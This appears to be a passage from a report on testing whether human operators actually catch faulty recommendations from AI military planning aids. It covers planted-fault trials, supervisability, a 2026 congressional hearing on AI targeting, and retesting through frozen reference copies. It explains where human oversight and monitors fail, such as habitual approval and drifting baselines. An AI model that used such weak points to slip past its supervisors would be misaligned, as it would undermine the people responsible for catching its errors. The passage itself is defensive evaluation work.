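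Operators also learn during testing. Once they have found one false closing time, they will check the next, so later trials tend to make the aid look better than it is. The evaluator should report each operator's first fault separately. The planner can cause the same problem if it remembers earlier sessions, because, as Richard and colleagues point out, such an agent changes from one trial to the next. The evaluator should reset the planner's memory between operators, or give every operator a planner with the same history.

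A test comparing two displays needs fewer operators if the difference in how often they catch faults is large. If operators catch 70% of faults with the existing display and 90% with the new one, the test needs about 62 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing all five faults this way would mean planting 620 faults, which takes 310 operators if each faces two. Few staffs could spare that many. Each operator could use both displays, as the Army's aviators did, but a fault they found with one display would no longer surprise them with the other.

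A realistic test might therefore cover one or two of the most dangerous faults and look only for large improvements. A test this small can't show that supervisors almost never miss a fault. If a mission can't tolerate a 5% miss rate, the staff should add an independent check, such as software that blocks a route through deep water, instead of relying on the supervisor to notice the fault.

### Evidence that supervision works

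Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating AI, drawn mainly from public US, UK and NATO material. They looked at how well these practices suit systems that pursue goals, use tools and remember past sessions. One assumption behind existing tests, which they call supervisability, is that a human operator can act as a control on the system. For this to hold, the operator needs an accurate mental model of the system, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene, enough time, and a manageable number of things to watch.

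In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system continuously reallocates military units. The software's output determines how many decisions each officer must review, and officers have the least time for review when the fighting is fastest. Approval rates may rise because the system has improved or because approving has become a habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why.

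Planted faults make those figures much easier to interpret, because an approval rate alone doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the bad ones.

The paper identifies supervisability but does not assess it, because that would require experiments with people, which were outside the review. It calls this the largest gap. Nobody has yet set criteria for how much awareness, time and workload are acceptable. Until someone does, it argues, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator is overseeing anything.

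Published accounts of military trials contain little evidence on how well operators catch bad plans. Accounts of the Air Force's DASH and MASH experiments cover speed and, for some rounds, the quality of the plans, but not how many bad plans operators caught or how long they took to catch them. The organisers may have recorded this without releasing it.

### What the Washington hearing can and can't establish

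Concern about supervision in the field has reached the US Congress. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses for a hearing on 16 September, from human-rights groups, think tanks and a university. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system, and a planted-fault test can do both.

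The Pentagon says that people remain in charge. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "humans make decisions". The article also cites sources who said that AI tools had flagged potential targets for commanders in the war with Iran. These accounts can both be true, but they don't show how carefully anyone examined the recommendations.

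The most serious case raised at the hearing was the missile strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, most of them young children. US military investigators have said US forces were probably responsible. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, Military Times reports, but the Pentagon has not released its findings.

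We can't yet learn anything about displays from this case, because the public doesn't know whether AI was involved, what the people who approved the strike saw, or how long they had. The school had once been inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval compound, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. An old record could therefore have misled an analyst who wasn't using AI. If AI did recommend the target, the fault could have been in the data, the software, the screen or the time allowed, and each would need a different remedy.

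Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing that the Pentagon should collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identified targets correctly and whether their errors contributed to civilian casualties. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's involvement to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. These records would help show how often AI-assisted targeting goes wrong. To learn whether a display contributed to an error, investigators would also need the recommendation, the age of the data behind it, what was on the screen, and how long the operator looked at it before approving.

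### Monitoring and retesting

A staff can keep the same records during ordinary use. Suppose its supervisors approve 990 of 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers with access to other sources find that three of 100 randomly chosen approvals were invalid. That suggests about 30 invalid approvals in all, although with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 84. A rise in invalid approvals would be a reason to repeat the planted-fault test. The faults themselves belong in exercises, because a false closing time in a real mission could strand a convoy.

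Software updates call for retesting, but the planner can also change between updates. Richard and colleagues describe a system that keeps a picture of the situation from one watch to the next, combining its own inferences with the original observations so that the officer taking over can't tell them apart. The version number stays the same as this picture changes, so nothing prompts a new test, even though the old results no longer apply to the system in use.

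One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests. Staff regularly run the copy and the working system on the same sample of real inputs and compare the results. A fixed comparison is important because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can end up counting a slow decline as normal. The working system is supposed to learn about the current mission, so some difference is expected, and people have to decide in advance how much should trigger a retest.

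US defence programmes may have to set such triggers for themselves. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI project through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. The main rules gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage it if its performance declines. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps, but it is scattered across other documents, and each programme office has to interpret it.

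The size of the retest should depend on what has changed. The following is a reasonable starting point.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained planner | The wrong recommendations, using the new planner's own mistakes |
| New alert thresholds | The late unit, the harmless delays and the silent alert system |
| A new screen layout or form of explanation | All five faults, after operators have had time to practise |
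| A new type of mission or a different group of operators | The whole test |
| No update, but different results from the frozen copy | A review of the differences, then the faults they could affect |

An improved planner needs a retest too. If its share of invalid plans falls from 10% to 1%, supervisors will see far fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. The drop would still be a large gain, but a smaller one if supervisors went from catching most invalid plans to catching almost none. Operators who took the first test will also remember the bridge's false closing time, so each retest needs new faults that are about as hard to find.
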